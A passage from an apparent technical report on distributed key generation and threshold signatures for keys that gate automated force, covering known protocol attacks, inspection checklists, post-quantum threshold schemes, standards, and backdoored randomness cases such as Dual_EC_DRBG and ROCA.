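These additions require extra rounds of messages, and Gennaro and colleagues showed in the 2007 version of their paper that some systems don't need them. Pedersen's simpler protocol is enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, the family to which FROST belongs. This is because attackers who found the joint private key could subtract their own contributions to get the sum of the honest ones, which would mean they had solved the discrete logarithm problem. Being able to choose between a few public keys doesn't help them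 solve it. The security proof for Pedersen's protocol gives a weaker guarantee for numbers of the same size, so the protocol needs larger numbers to match the proven strength of the repaired one.

*Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same bias is harmless for Schnorr signatures but makes threshold versions of ECDSA, another widely used type, insecure.

### The last custodian to speak

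The argument that bias is harmless depends on the attackers knowing their own contributions. If the protocol doesn't require them to, a far more serious attack is possible.

If the three custodians only announced public contributions and multiplied them, without exchanging any pieces, the last to announce could choose the joint key. Suppose custodians 1 and 2 announce 8 and 9, whose product is 3 modulo 23. Custodian 3 waits for both numbers, then picks 4 as the joint private key, for which the public key is 16. It announces 13, because 3 × 13 = 39, which is 16 modulo 23. The others accept 16 as the joint public key, and only custodian 3 knows that the private key is 4, which makes it a trusted dealer without the others' consent. Modular division is easy even with very large numbers, so the attack works just as well on full-size keys.

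Feldman's check is an obstacle for custodian 3, which must also send pieces of a line that starts at the exponent of 13. With numbers as large as those in a real system, it wouldn't know that exponent. It can still satisfy one honest custodian. If it sends custodian 1 the piece 5, it can work backwards to a second commitment of 6, which passes because 13 × 6 and 2⁵ both equal 9 modulo 23. Custodian 2 will check its piece against 13 × 6², which is 8, so custodian 3 would need to send it the exponent of 8. That exponent is 3 here, but in a real system custodian 3 couldn't find it, so custodian 2 would complain.

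In general, the last custodian can satisfy k−1 honest checkers, but all the other members must be accomplices who keep quiet about bad pieces. The attack therefore takes n−k+1 colluders, including the custodian. For a 5 of 9 key that means five, who could use the key anyway. But three are enough for a 7 of 9 key, and a single member can take over a 9 of 9 key. Without further protection, a group that raises its threshold to be safer makes this attack easier. Pedersen required n to be at least 2k−1, which excludes the keys that fewer than k colluders could take over.

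Baird describes the attack in *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* and says it first turned up in Drand, a network that produces public random numbers and needed a threshold above half. Drand responded by choosing a threshold closer to half. Baird's construction uses n−k+2 colluders, one more than necessary, because it leaves part of the attacker's polynomial unused. It also works against the repaired protocol of Gennaro and colleagues when the threshold is too high for the honest members to form a quorum.

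Baird's remedy is for every custodian to publish a hash of its commitments before anyone reveals them. A hash is a short fingerprint that fixes data without disclosing it. Custodian 3 would then have to choose its number before seeing the 8 and the 9. Pedersen included a similar step in 1991, though only for the public contributions.

### Proving knowledge of a contribution

Custodian 3 knew that the joint key was 4, but it didn't know the exponent of the 13 it had announced. Another way to stop the attack is therefore to make each custodian prove that it knows the exponent of the number it announces, without revealing that exponent.

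The proof is a Schnorr signature made with the contribution as the private key. Custodian 1, whose contribution is 3, picks a random number, say 4, and announces 2⁴ = 16. A hash of that announcement and some other public values produces a challenge, say 5. Custodian 1 answers with 4 + 5 × 3 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. The others check that 2⁸ and 16 × 8⁵ are equal modulo 23, where the 8 in 8⁵ is Custodian 1's public value, 2³. Both are 3.

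Anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same announcement must know the contribution, because they can calculate it from the two answers. If the challenge had been 2, the answer would have been 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The two answers, 8 and 10, differ by −2, or 9 modulo 11, and the challenges differ by 3, so the contribution is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. The hash fixes the challenge only after the announcement, so a custodian who doesn't know its contribution can't prepare an answer that fits.

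Pedersen's protocol with these proofs is called PedPop, short for "Pedersen DKG with proofs of possession". Ruffing and Nick, in *ChillDKG*, turn it into a complete draft standard for Bitcoin wallets that use FROST. Each participant signs its own number in the list of participants, so nobody can copy another's contribution together with its proof. PedPop still allows some bias, since the last participant can try many contributions whose secrets it knows until the public key has a pattern it likes. Cryptographers have proved that PedPop combined with FROST is secure despite this bias. Ruffing and Nick warn against using ChillDKG with any other signature or decryption scheme unless that combination has been analysed separately.

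They also address a problem that the arithmetic doesn't solve. In a 2-of-3 group, a malicious member could send a good piece to one honest member and a bad piece to the other. The first would believe the protocol had succeeded, while the second would have no usable share. If the first then sent money to the new public key, nobody could move it without the malicious member's help. With a force-gating key, a manufacturer might load the public key into a thousand drones before anyone found out that one custodian had no usable share.

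ChillDKG therefore ends with an equality check. Every participant signs a record of the session and accepts the key only after receiving valid signatures from all n. An honest participant whose connection failed before it received them all can still accept the key later, once it receives the full set, which Ruffing and Nick call a success certificate. The check works only if the participants have authentic copies of one another's long-term public keys, so each pair should compare them over a separate channel, such as in person.

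Even this simple step initially had a security flaw, because the final signatures did not cover the entire message. *BIP Draft* (Ruffing, 2024) reports that the flaw was corrected in December 2024, five months after the draft was announced. The companion standard for signing, siv2r's *BIP445*, is also young. It lists several experimental implementations, including one that uses ChillDKG.

ChillDKG also lets a participant who loses its device recover its share from its long-term secret key and the session record, which contains every share in encrypted form. An untrusted storage company can hold the record. But anyone who copies the long-term secret keys of k participants, even years later, can combine them with the record to rebuild the whole key. Each custodian of a force-gating key therefore has to guard its long-term secret key as closely as its share.

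### What no protocol can guarantee

Protocol designers measure a protocol's length in rounds, and every custodian sends its messages once per round. Katz proved in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that no one-round protocol can produce an unbiased public key, whatever the custodians set up beforehand. A single dishonest custodian can bias the key without quitting the protocol.

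That custodian waits for the others' messages and works out the key. If it dislikes the result, it redraws its own random numbers and sends messages based on the new ones. Katz's proof shows that at least one custodian can bias the key this way. Suppose a binary feature of the public key is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If all n custodians redrew their numbers, the feature would change half of the time. If they redrew one after another, the probabilities of a change at each step would have to add up to at least one half, so at least one custodian's redraw must change the feature with a probability of at least 1/(2n). Half of those changes are in the direction the custodian wants. By redrawing only when it is dissatisfied, it gets the value it wants with a probability of at least 1/2 + 1/(4n), which is 55 per cent for five custodians.

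Two rounds are enough to prevent this. In one of Katz's protocols, each custodian first broadcasts its pieces in encrypted form, with a proof that they lie on a proper polynomial. Everyone can check the proof, so there is no need for complaints. Nobody can work out the public key yet, but the valid messages have already fixed it. Each custodian then adds the pieces meant for it and publishes a commitment to the total. Any k of these commitments give the public key, so a custodian who quits at that point doesn't change it. The repaired protocol of Gennaro and colleagues takes six rounds, and Katz knew of only one other explicit protocol that was fully secure.

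"Fully secure" here means that dishonest custodians can neither bias the key nor stop the others from producing one. Katz notes that this is impossible unless a majority of the custodians are honest. The proof relies on an older result about tossing a coin by exchanging messages. Someone always learns the outcome first and can quit if they dislike it. An honest majority can rebuild the missing contribution from the pieces it holds and continue. Without an honest majority, the honest custodians may be too few to rebuild it, and they must either stop or continue with a different key. Either choice gives the person who quit some control over the result.

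This matters for high thresholds. A 5 of 9 key has to be safe against four colluders, which leaves five honest custodians, so full security is possible. A 7 of 9 key has to be safe against six colluders, who are a majority. Most work on verifiable secret sharing assumes an honest majority for this reason. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* explains this and gives a variant of Feldman's scheme that doesn't need one. Protocols for high thresholds usually protect the key but don't guarantee that key generation will finish. ChillDKG works for any threshold, but any single participant can make it fail.

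Ruffing and Nick defend that choice because dropping an unresponsive participant would turn a 7-of-9 key into a 6-of-8 key before anyone had used it, and would let whoever relays the messages exclude people at will. They expect most users setting up an important key to prefer investigating a failure to continuing without a member. Investigating makes even more sense for a key that gates force, since a plotter could exploit a rule that drops the supreme court whenever its connection fails.

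The drawback is that an interior ministry opposed to shared control can stall the process indefinitely and blame its software. ChillDKG lets honest participants name a suspect, but the others generally can't verify the accusation. The group should therefore agree in advance who will investigate a failed run and how long a member may delay. It should also record every attempt, because each run draws a new key and a member could keep causing failures until it gets a public key it prefers. About a thousand runs would let that member fix ten bits of the public key. It still wouldn't know the private key, but the group should send an inspector long before a custodian's equipment has failed hundreds of times.

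### Checks before accepting the key

Programmers have left out checks that look trivial on paper, and either of two such omissions could ruin a key that gates automated force.

One concerns the custodians' numbers. As in Shamir's scheme, no custodian may have the number 0. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) reported that a participant could steal other users' secret keys by choosing a malicious number at the start. The flaw affected the threshold signature library of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and most of the library's active offshoots. The library rejected 0 but not the other numbers equivalent to it. In the small example, custodian 3 could call itself number 11, which is 0 modulo 11. Custodian 1 would then send it 3 + 2 × 11 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11, and custodian 2 would send it 5 + 4 × 11 = 49, which is 5. These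 are their full contributions to the key, so custodian 3 can add its own 9 to get 17, which is 6 modulo 11, the key.

The other flaw lets one member secretly raise the threshold. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found it while reviewing software for the cryptocurrency exchange Chainflip. That software was protected, but according to the firm's *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024), ten other implementations were vulnerable, including the reference implementation of FROST. The firm told their maintainers in January 2024, and four replied that they had fixed the problem or were going to.

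In a 2 of 3 group, every custodian should pick a line. Suppose custodian 3 instead picks the curve 9 + z + 3z² and publishes three commitments, 6, 2 and 8. It sends custodian 2 the piece 1. Custodian 2 computes 2¹ = 2 and compares it with 6 × 2² × 8⁴, which is also 2, so the piece passes. The public key is still 18, but the final shares are 5, 10 and 10, which lie on a curve that takes three points to determine. When custodians 1 and 2 combine their shares in the usual way, they get 2 × 5 − 10 = 0 instead of the private key, 6.

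Max He points out in *Security Analysis of DKG Threshold Raising Vulnerability* that the attacker can also choose a curve that takes four points, so that three custodians can never use the key. The milder version, with a curve that takes three points, may be more useful to an attacker. Custodian 3 knows the extra term, 3z², and can correct for it. Working with custodian 1, it subtracts 3 from custodian 1's share and 27 from its own, which gives 2 and 5, and those two shares recover 6. When the two sign together, custodian 3 can hide the whole correction in its own part of the signature. Custodian 3 can then use the key with either colleague, but the two colleagues can't use it without custodian 3, which gives custodian 3 a veto they never agreed to. The custodians could have prevented this by counting the commitments, because a k of n key needs exactly k commitments from each custodian.

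These are the checks that each custodian should make, or that an inspector should look for in the records:

| Stage | Check | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Each pair of custodians has compared long-term public keys in person or over a separate channel | An impostor takes a custodian's place |
| Before starting | The custodians' numbers are all different, and none is 0, after reduction by the modulus used for shares | One custodian receives the whole key, or the software crashes |
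| Commitments arrive | Every custodian has sent exactly k of them | One custodian gains a secret veto or makes the key useless |
| Commitments arrive | Every proof of knowledge is valid and tied to its sender's number | The last custodian to speak chooses the key |
| Pieces arrive | Every piece fits its sender's commitments | A custodian ends up with a useless share |
| At the end | All n custodians have signed the same record, which includes k, the list of members and the public key | Some custodians believe in a key that others never accepted |
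| At the end | The public key in the machine is the one in the record | The installer has put in a key of its own |

The rule for the custodians' numbers follows *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*, a guide for programmers. If the protocol has the custodians publish hashes first, the inspector should also check that every hash arrived before anyone revealed a commitment, and that each commitment matches its hash.

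Finally, the custodians should sign a harmless test message with the key before anyone relies on it. One successful test isn't enough, because a saboteur who takes part can hide a raised threshold. For the 3 of 5 drone key, custodians 1, 2 and 3 could sign one message, custodians 3, 4 and 5 another, and custodians 1, 2 and 4 a third. Each custodian then sits out at least once, and a signature would fail when a lone saboteur was absent. Two saboteurs could still hide the change if at least one of them took part in every test, so the custodians would have to test all ten quorums to rule that out.

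## Matching the protocol to what the key unlocks

Pedersen's protocol and its successors generate one type of key, in which the private key is a secret exponent and the public key is a fixed base raised to that exponent. Schnorr, BLS and ECDSA signatures all use keys of this type, and so does a common way of encrypting files. ML-DSA, a signature standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed to withstand quantum computers, uses a different type of key that is much harder to generate jointly. The custodians should find out which signatures the machine can check, or which encryption it can decrypt, before they choose a protocol.

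### Schnorr, BLS and ECDSA signatures

The three older types of signature differ mainly in how much work the custodians have to do each time they sign.

A Schnorr signature is r + c × key, where r is a random number and c is a public one. Computing it takes only addition and multiplication by c, so custodians can do it on their shares. FROST takes two rounds because the custodians must first generate r together.

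BLS signatures are simpler still, because they use no random number. The signer turns the message into a number and raises it to the power of the key. If the message's number is 8 and the key is 6, the signature is 8⁶ = 13, modulo 23. Custodian 1, whose share is 2, sends 8² = 18, and custodian 2, whose share is 9, sends 8⁹ = 9. Anyone can combine the two with the usual weights, 2 and −1, to get 18² ÷ 9 = 13. (Checking a BLS signature requires a special elliptic curve, which can't be shown with numbers this small.) Each custodian sends one message and doesn't have to be online with the others, so a judge could approve an order in the morning and an auditor in the evening. However, BLS is not a NIST standard, so equipment restricted to those standards can't use it.

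ECDSA is harder because its formula, (h + x × key) ÷ r, combines two numbers that nobody holds whole. Suppose custodian 1 holds 1 as its part of r and 4 as its part of the key, while custodian 2 holds 3 and 2. Then r is 4, the key is 6, and their product is 24, or 2 modulo 11. If each custodian multiplies its own two parts, they get 4 and 6, which add up to only 10. The missing terms, 1 × 2 and 3 × 4, each need one number from each custodian, and neither custodian may reveal its numbers. Protocols can compute such terms in secret, but they require extra messages and more complicated code.

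The security company Silence Laboratories ranks the three in the same order, calling joint BLS signing "almost trivial" and joint ECDSA harder but practical. It adds that with the older RSA system, joint signing is easy but joint key generation is very complex. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and the group would have to find those primes without anyone seeing them.

Schnorr is probably the best choice for a new machine that will check one of these older signatures, because FROST has a published specification and ChillDKG was written for FROST. ECDSA makes sense mainly when the machine already checks ECDSA signatures and nobody can change that.

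### Why lattice keys are harder to generate jointly

ML-DSA belongs to lattice cryptography, which hides a secret by adding small errors. Its public key is essentially t = A × s + e, where A is a public table of numbers, and s and e are lists of small secret numbers. For example, using single numbers modulo 23, A = 5, s = 3 and e = 1 give t = 16. Without the error, t would be 15, and anyone could divide it by 5 to find s. The errors must be small because if e could be anything, every possible s would fit the public key. In ML-DSA-65, the middle of three strengths, s and e together contain 2,816 numbers, all from −4 to 4.

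This limit rules out adding up the custodians' contributions. If two custodians each contribute a random number from −4 to 4, the total falls outside the range for 20 of the 81 possible pairs. Among 2,816 such totals, some would almost certainly be out of range. Smaller contributions would keep the totals in range, but the totals would cluster around zero, which is not how the standard chooses its keys. With five custodians, even contributions from −1 to 1 could add up to 5, which is out of range.

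Cheating is also harder to detect. Shamir's method spreads pieces over the whole range of the modulus, which is about 8.4 million in ML-DSA, so a recipient can't tell from one piece whether the sender's secret number was 3 or 3 million.

Feldman's check does not help, because its natural equivalent here publishes A × s without any error. An earlier version of the joint ML-DSA scheme in *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) made this mistake. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, July 2026) showed that anyone who watched the key-generation broadcast could recover every custodian's share with ordinary algebra. The scheme's current version publishes only the total, with its error.

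The remedy is for the group to generate each small number jointly, as *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) and the current version of TALUS do. For example, the custodians could create shares of four random bits that none of them can see and treat the bits as a number from 0 to 15. They use the shares to test whether the number is at most 8, reveal only the result, and start again if it is larger. Subtracting 4 from an accepted number gives a random value between −4 and 4. Because A is public, each custodian can then compute its share of A × s + e alone, and the group reveals the total.

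Signing is difficult for a related reason. An ML-DSA signer computes y + c × s, where y is a fresh random list, and must discard the result and retry if any number in it is too large, because it could reveal part of the secret. Custodians must make this check without showing one another the secret numbers involved, and they must also hash a value derived from y. Bienstock and colleagues estimate that hashing this value while it is split into shares would take millions of arithmetic steps. They add a little extra noise to the value and prove that the custodians can then reveal it safely, even when the attempt fails, so each can hash it on an ordinary computer.

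### Joint ML-DSA schemes in 2026

Several published schemes produce signatures that pass the standard ML-DSA check. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) describes one from January 2026 that still needs a trusted dealer, and lists the joint generation of suitable shares as an open problem. That scheme is therefore unsuitable for a force-gating key. TALUS, Quorus and the scheme in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino et al., 2026) all generate the key jointly.

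| Scheme | Key generation | Custodians | Dishonest custodians allowed | Online rounds | Reported cost of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kao | Trusted dealer | Tested up to 32 of 45 | k−1, with extra trust in hardware or in one of two servers for some versions | 2 to 5 | 5.8 to 22 ms for 3 of 5 |
| Kao and Chang (TALUS) | Joint | Any number | k−1, but n must be at least 2k−1 without special hardware | 1 with special hardware, 2 without | 1.5 or 4.1 ms of computing for k = 3, without network delays |
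| Bienstock and colleagues (Quorus) | Joint | Up to 64 signers | Fewer than half of those signing | 16 to 29 by Kao's count | At least 150 KB per custodian per attempt |
| Celi and colleagues | Joint | Up to 6 | k−1 | 4, after 2 in advance | 21 KB to 1.05 MB per custodian; under a second per attempt between continents |

The times are not directly comparable because only Celi and colleagues' figure clearly includes messages between continents. Over those distances, the number of rounds affects signing time more than computation does. Celi and colleagues put Quorus at 23 to 79 online rounds for five custodians, counting retries. If each round took a fifth of a second, a signature would take 5 to 16 seconds, which is tolerable for unlocking a depot but not for an urgent order.

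For the 3 of 5 drone key, the limits on dishonest custodians matter more than speed. The *Quorus* preview that Bienstock and colleagues sent to NIST requires a majority of the signing custodians to be honest. If both ministries are dishonest and sign with the supreme court, they outnumber it, and the security proof no longer applies. To keep two dishonest custodians in the minority, all five would have to take part in every signature. Any one of them could then block an order, which is not what the group agreed to when it chose 3 of 5.

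TALUS lets three custodians sign, but all five must first help prepare the random numbers, and each number works for only one named quorum. Kao and Chang added the one-quorum rule after Jo (2026), in *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4*, found that a dishonest coordinator with k−1 accomplices could use one random number with two different quorums. Reusing a random number also exposes a Schnorr key. In the earlier example, r = 4 and c = 3 gave the signature 0. If the custodians used the same r with c = 5, the signature would be 4 + 5 × 6 = 34, or 1 modulo 11. The signatures differ by 1 and the values of c differ by 2, so the key is 1 ÷ 2 = 6 modulo 11.

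TALUS also has a one-round version that relies on an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor. The enclave holds the random number behind each signature, so anyone who could read its memory could work out the signing key from a single signature. Custodians who chose this version to save a round would be trusting a single device again.

Even without an enclave, each TALUS signature leaks a little about the key. Kao and Chang limit a key to about 8,000 signatures at the lowest security level and 16,000 at the other two. After that the group has to generate a new key, because giving the custodians new shares of the old one does not undo the leak. A fleet of 1,000 drones that each received one separately signed order a day would reach the higher limit in about 16 days, and every drone would then need a new public key. Petrie's off-switch, which needs thousands of signed licences per chip and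 has a fixed public key, could not use TALUS.

Celi and colleagues' scheme suits five custodians best, because it needs no honest majority and allows up to six custodians. The limit comes from its use of replicated secret sharing. If k custodians are needed to sign, the scheme makes a separate piece of the key for every group of k−1 custodians and gives it to everyone outside that group, so each group lacks the piece made for it. A 3 of 5 key has 10 pieces, but a 5 of 9 key has 126, and the more short pieces the signers have to combine, the harder it is to keep the result small enough.

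All of this work is recent, and Bienstock and colleagues warn that their code is not safe for production. If the machine can count signatures from several public keys, as in the flexHEG designs, the custodians can use ordinary ML-DSA key pairs instead of joint ML-DSA. An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 3.3 KB, so three add only about 10 KB to an order.

### The encryptor as a second dealer

A decryption gate has a weakness that no joint protocol for the main key can remove. Public-key encryption is slow and works on short numbers, while a large model can fill a terabyte. The software therefore encrypts the file with a fast symmetric cipher, usually AES, which uses the same secret data key to encrypt and decrypt. It then encrypts only the data key under the custodians' public key.

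Let the joint public key be 18, as before, and the data key 9. The encryptor picks a random number, 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. It then multiplies the data key by 18³ = 13 and publishes the result, 9 × 13 = 117, which is 2 modulo 23. To recover the data key, custodians 1 and 2 compute 8² = 18 and 8⁹ = 9, combine them into 13 as in the BLS example, and divide 2 by 13 to get 9. Nobody ever held the joint private key, but the encryptor is a second dealer because it chose the data key and can open the file without any custodian.

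An encryptor who keeps the data key gains a lot in practice, despite having had the unencrypted model too. A terabyte-sized model is hard to hide or smuggle out of a building, whereas a data key is at most 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper. Its holder can wait for years and then decrypt any encrypted copy, including the one in a captured drone.

One remedy is to encrypt the file inside a device that generates the data key, encrypts that key under the joint public key, erases the unencrypted copy and attests to having done so. This is fast enough for any file, but the custodians must trust the device and its maker.

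The other remedy is for the custodians to generate the data key jointly and run AES on their shares of it. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a terabyte is 6.25 × 10¹⁰ blocks. With a 128-bit key, each block goes through 160 table lookups, which makes 10 trillion lookups for the file, and the custodians have to exchange data for them. If a lookup cost each custodian only four bytes of messages, each would send 40 terabytes. The total time depends on how many blocks the group can process per second:

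| Blocks per second | Time to encrypt one terabyte | Time to encrypt 100 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 2 years | 1.7 hours |
| 10,000 | 72 days | 10 minutes |
| 100,000 | 7 days | 1 minute |
| 1,000,000 | 17 hours | 6 seconds |

An ordinary processor decrypts a terabyte in minutes. A group using joint AES would need to process about 720,000 blocks per second to finish within a day. Two teams have proposed joint AES to NIST, under the names MiniMPC and Maestro, but their speeds on a common platform are not yet known. NIST (2026) will require each team to report measured performance in the next phase, though as of November 2026 it had not set a deadline. Joint AES therefore looks reasonable for a drone's control software but doubtful for a large model, especially if the custodians are far apart.

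When a quorum unlocks the data key to open the file, the machine that runs the model gets a copy of the key, and so does anyone who can read that machine's memory. The custodians then lose control of that file, unless the machine is a device designed not to release the key or the custodians decrypt the file jointly each time, which takes as much work as encrypting it jointly.

Joint key generation is less useful for a single file, because the encryptor or its device knows the data key anyway. Either can split that key by Shamir's method and encrypt each share to one custodian's own public key, which requires the same quorum and trust in the same party as a joint key would. A joint public key is worth the extra work when many people will encrypt files over several years, because each of them then knows only the data keys for their own files.

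### Custodians in different countries

A network is synchronous if every message arrives within a known time, so a custodian who misses the deadline is at fault and the others can continue without them. In an asynchronous network, messages between honest custodians arrive eventually, but with no known time limit, so the group can't tell a dishonest custodian from one with a slow connection.

Asynchronous protocols tolerate fewer dishonest custodians than synchronous ones. If f of the n custodians may be dishonest, the group can wait for only n−f answers, because the others may never come. But the missing answers could all belong to slow, honest custodians, so f of the answers received could be dishonest. The remaining n−2f honest answers outnumber them only if n > 3f. An asynchronous protocol therefore needs seven custodians to tolerate two dishonest ones and can tolerate only one out of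 five, while a synchronous protocol can tolerate two out of five.

Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, measured the speed of seven asynchronous protocols, which they programmed in a common framework and ran with both honest and faulty dealers. No protocol was best on every measure. Those designed to be fast when everyone follows the protocol slowed down sharply when a dealer was faulty. A group that generates one key in ten years has little use for that speed and should prefer a protocol whose performance stays predictable when someone cheats.

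A current example is the key-generation protocol that Breidenbach and colleagues designed for the Chainlink network, intended for 16 to 64 members who generate a key at most every 15 minutes. They reject protocols that are secure only in a synchronous network, because global networks aren't synchronous. Participants called dealers publish their encrypted pieces, with proofs that the pieces are correct, on a channel that shows everyone the same messages in the same order. Anyone with the participants' public keys can check the finished record, which would help an inspector who wasn't present when the key was generated.

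The custodians who receive the shares don't have to send anything, so a court could keep its device disconnected from any network and carry the record to it. But if the dealers and the custodians are different people, the custodians have to trust that the dealers don't all collude, since together they would know the key. If the members run the broadcast channel themselves, it is secure only if fewer than a third of them are corrupt, even though the threshold for the key can be higher. For the drone key, that means only one of the five custodians can be corrupt, so the group might prefer an outside channel such as a public blockchain.

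Quorus, by contrast, assumes a synchronous network. Custodians can make that assumption safer by allowing a day for each round, which makes a six-round protocol last about a week. Long deadlines do not help against someone who can cut a custodian's connection for days. If the interior ministry runs the government network, it could make the audit office look dishonest by cutting its connection, so meeting in one building would be safer.

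### Where the standards stand

No finished standard covers the whole task. RFC 9591 specifies FROST signing but not joint key generation. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit methods for generating and using shared keys. One category covers joint key generation, with subcategories for elliptic-curve, RSA, lattice and hash-based keys, and for secret random bits such as an AES key. A jointly generated key must be interchangeable with an ordinary one, so existing machines can use it. Submitters must also prove their schemes secure against participants who actively cheat.

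By November 2026 NIST listed 60 previews, the short descriptions that teams must submit before their full packages. Eleven of them include that key-generation category. TORTL is the only one listed under it alone, and covers both elliptic-curve and lattice keys. The FROST team's preview is listed only under signing. The previews for TORTL, TALUS and Mithril, which is based on Celi and colleagues' scheme, all disclose patents or pending patents that may apply. A government should check these before it builds any of the three into equipment.

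The full packages will include a specification, open-source code, measurements and notes on patents. NIST will then analyse them in public and may recommend further steps, but it has not promised to standardise any of them. Its standards do not cover national security information, where the NSA's approval matters instead.

### How long the key has to last

A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and calculate a full-size private key from its public key as easily as it could calculate 6 from 18 in the example. Joint generation would not prevent this, because the attacker would need nothing from the custodians. A signing gate with a Schnorr key stays safe if someone replaces the public key in every machine before such a computer exists. Replacing the key of a decryption gate does not protect files that are already encrypted, because an attacker can copy an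 encrypted file and its locked data key today and open them when the computer arrives. New files that must stay secret for many years therefore need post-quantum encryption now. Several previews, including Amber, Adamas and THQC, propose joint decryption for post-quantum systems. Until one of them is ready, the encryptor can split the data key and encrypt each share to a different custodian's own post-quantum key.

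A new signing gate should use ML-DSA, so that its safety does not depend on someone replacing every Schnorr key in time. The custodians should still be able to replace the public key in case someone finds an attack on lattice cryptography, but only through an approval procedure at least as strict as the one for orders. The hardest case is a chip such as Petrie's off-switch, whose public key nobody can replace. Its designers could make it require both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based one, which relies on neither lattices nor discrete logarithms, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes. But a hash-based public key is computed by hashing many secret numbers, and hashing numbers that are split into shares is slow. It would be more practical for each custodian to generate its own hash-based key and for the chip to count the signatures, if the chip has room for several public keys.

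## Checking the random numbers and the devices

The protocols described so far all rely on each custodian's device to pick numbers that nobody else can predict. In the three-custodian example, custodian 1's device picked the line 3 + 2z. Suppose the device's maker can predict every number it picks, including the key it uses to decrypt the pieces from the other custodians. The maker can then record the network traffic, decrypt those pieces, 9 and 10, and add the device's own 5 to get custodian 1's share, 2. If custodian 2 uses the same model of device, the maker also learns the share 9 and can compute the key, 6, from the two shares. The maker then has a hidden copy of the key, even though the custodians followed the protocol and every check passed.

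### Leaks in correct outputs

A device can also pick good random numbers and then leak the key in messages that look normal. Young and Yung (1996) began the study of such devices, called kleptography, in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*. *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (2018) defines a kleptographic attack as a change to a cryptographic system that leaks secrets to whoever made the change, and that an honest user can't detect from the system's inputs and outputs.

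The attack is possible because most cryptographic outputs depend on a random choice. In the small example, a Schnorr signer can pick any of eleven values for r, so each message has eleven valid signatures. A subverted device makes choices that carry information about the key, encrypted so that only the maker can read it. If the device encrypts with the maker's public key, an engineer who takes it apart can prove that it is subverted but can't read what it has leaked.

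Keeping the device offline doesn't prevent this, because its signatures have to leave it. *How Perfect Offline Wallets Can Still Leak Bitcoin Private Keys* (2015) makes this point about devices that sign payments. In a signing gate, the maker would only need to intercept signed orders on their way to the drones.

Testing a device's output can't reveal a well-made trapdoor. Any such test is a calculation, such as counting how often each digit occurs. If the maker's encryption is sound, no feasible calculation can distinguish the device's choices from random ones without the maker's secret, because doing so would break the encryption. Testing a billion outputs instead of a thousand doesn't help. Output tests are still worth running because they catch accidental faults, such as a generator that gets stuck and repeats itself.

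BLS signatures have an advantage here because each message has only one valid signature under a given key, so a device cannot hide information in its choice of signature.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Software usually stretches a short unpredictable input into as many random-looking numbers as a program needs. NIST standardised one method for doing this, Dual_EC_DRBG, in June 2006. NIST (2014) acknowledged in slides from its later review that the NSA had provided the method.

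The method uses two public constants, P and Q. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that whoever generated P and Q could know a secret number linking them and use it to predict all later outputs from a single one. The second base in the repaired key-generation protocol has the same weakness. In the example, that base was 3, which was safe only if nobody knew that 3 is 2⁸.

John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. Deriving Q by an open calculation would have made it much harder for anyone to know that private key. Johnson wrote that the NSA had blocked this idea and that it could not be discussed publicly.

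Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible trapdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the method in its standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. NIST's *Random Bit Generation* records that the method was removed from the standard in a November 2014 revision.

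Nobody has published the secret number behind the standard's constants, so the case that the NSA kept it rests on these documents and on how the agency behaved, but even the possibility is reason enough for a custodian to be concerned. Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST's list of validated products included Dual_EC_DRBG in dozens of commercial software libraries. Validation confirms that a product follows the standard, so it would not have flagged the suspect constants, which were part of the standard. According to NIST (2014), its advisers later recommended that it employ more technical staff in cryptography and clarify its relationship with the NSA.

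### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

ROCA is a flaw in a software library that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. Nemec, Sys and colleagues published it in 2017 in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. The library built the secret primes for RSA keys by a formula, probably to save time, and the formula left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. Anyone could recognise an affected public key in microseconds. Working out the private key for the common 2,048-bit size would have cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing.

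The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gives a later figure of at least a billion chips. Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 identity cards on 3 November 2017. The authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that cardholders had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March and that officials knew of no misuse.

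The devices affected by ROCA had certificates under two demanding schemes, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. Nemec and colleagues note that Infineon supplied the library without its source code, even for certification, and that the certification process awards points for keeping a design hard to obtain. They found the flaw by studying many keys from the chips. This worked because the flaw, which was apparently accidental, left a pattern in the keys, but a deliberate trapdoor need not leave one.

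Estonia learned of the problem from the researchers after the usual warning channels, including vendor notices, had failed. It could repair the cards remotely partly because their software contained more than one cryptographic library. A custodian's device should have a similar fallback, and the custodians should have a contract that requires the maker to report flaws to them directly.

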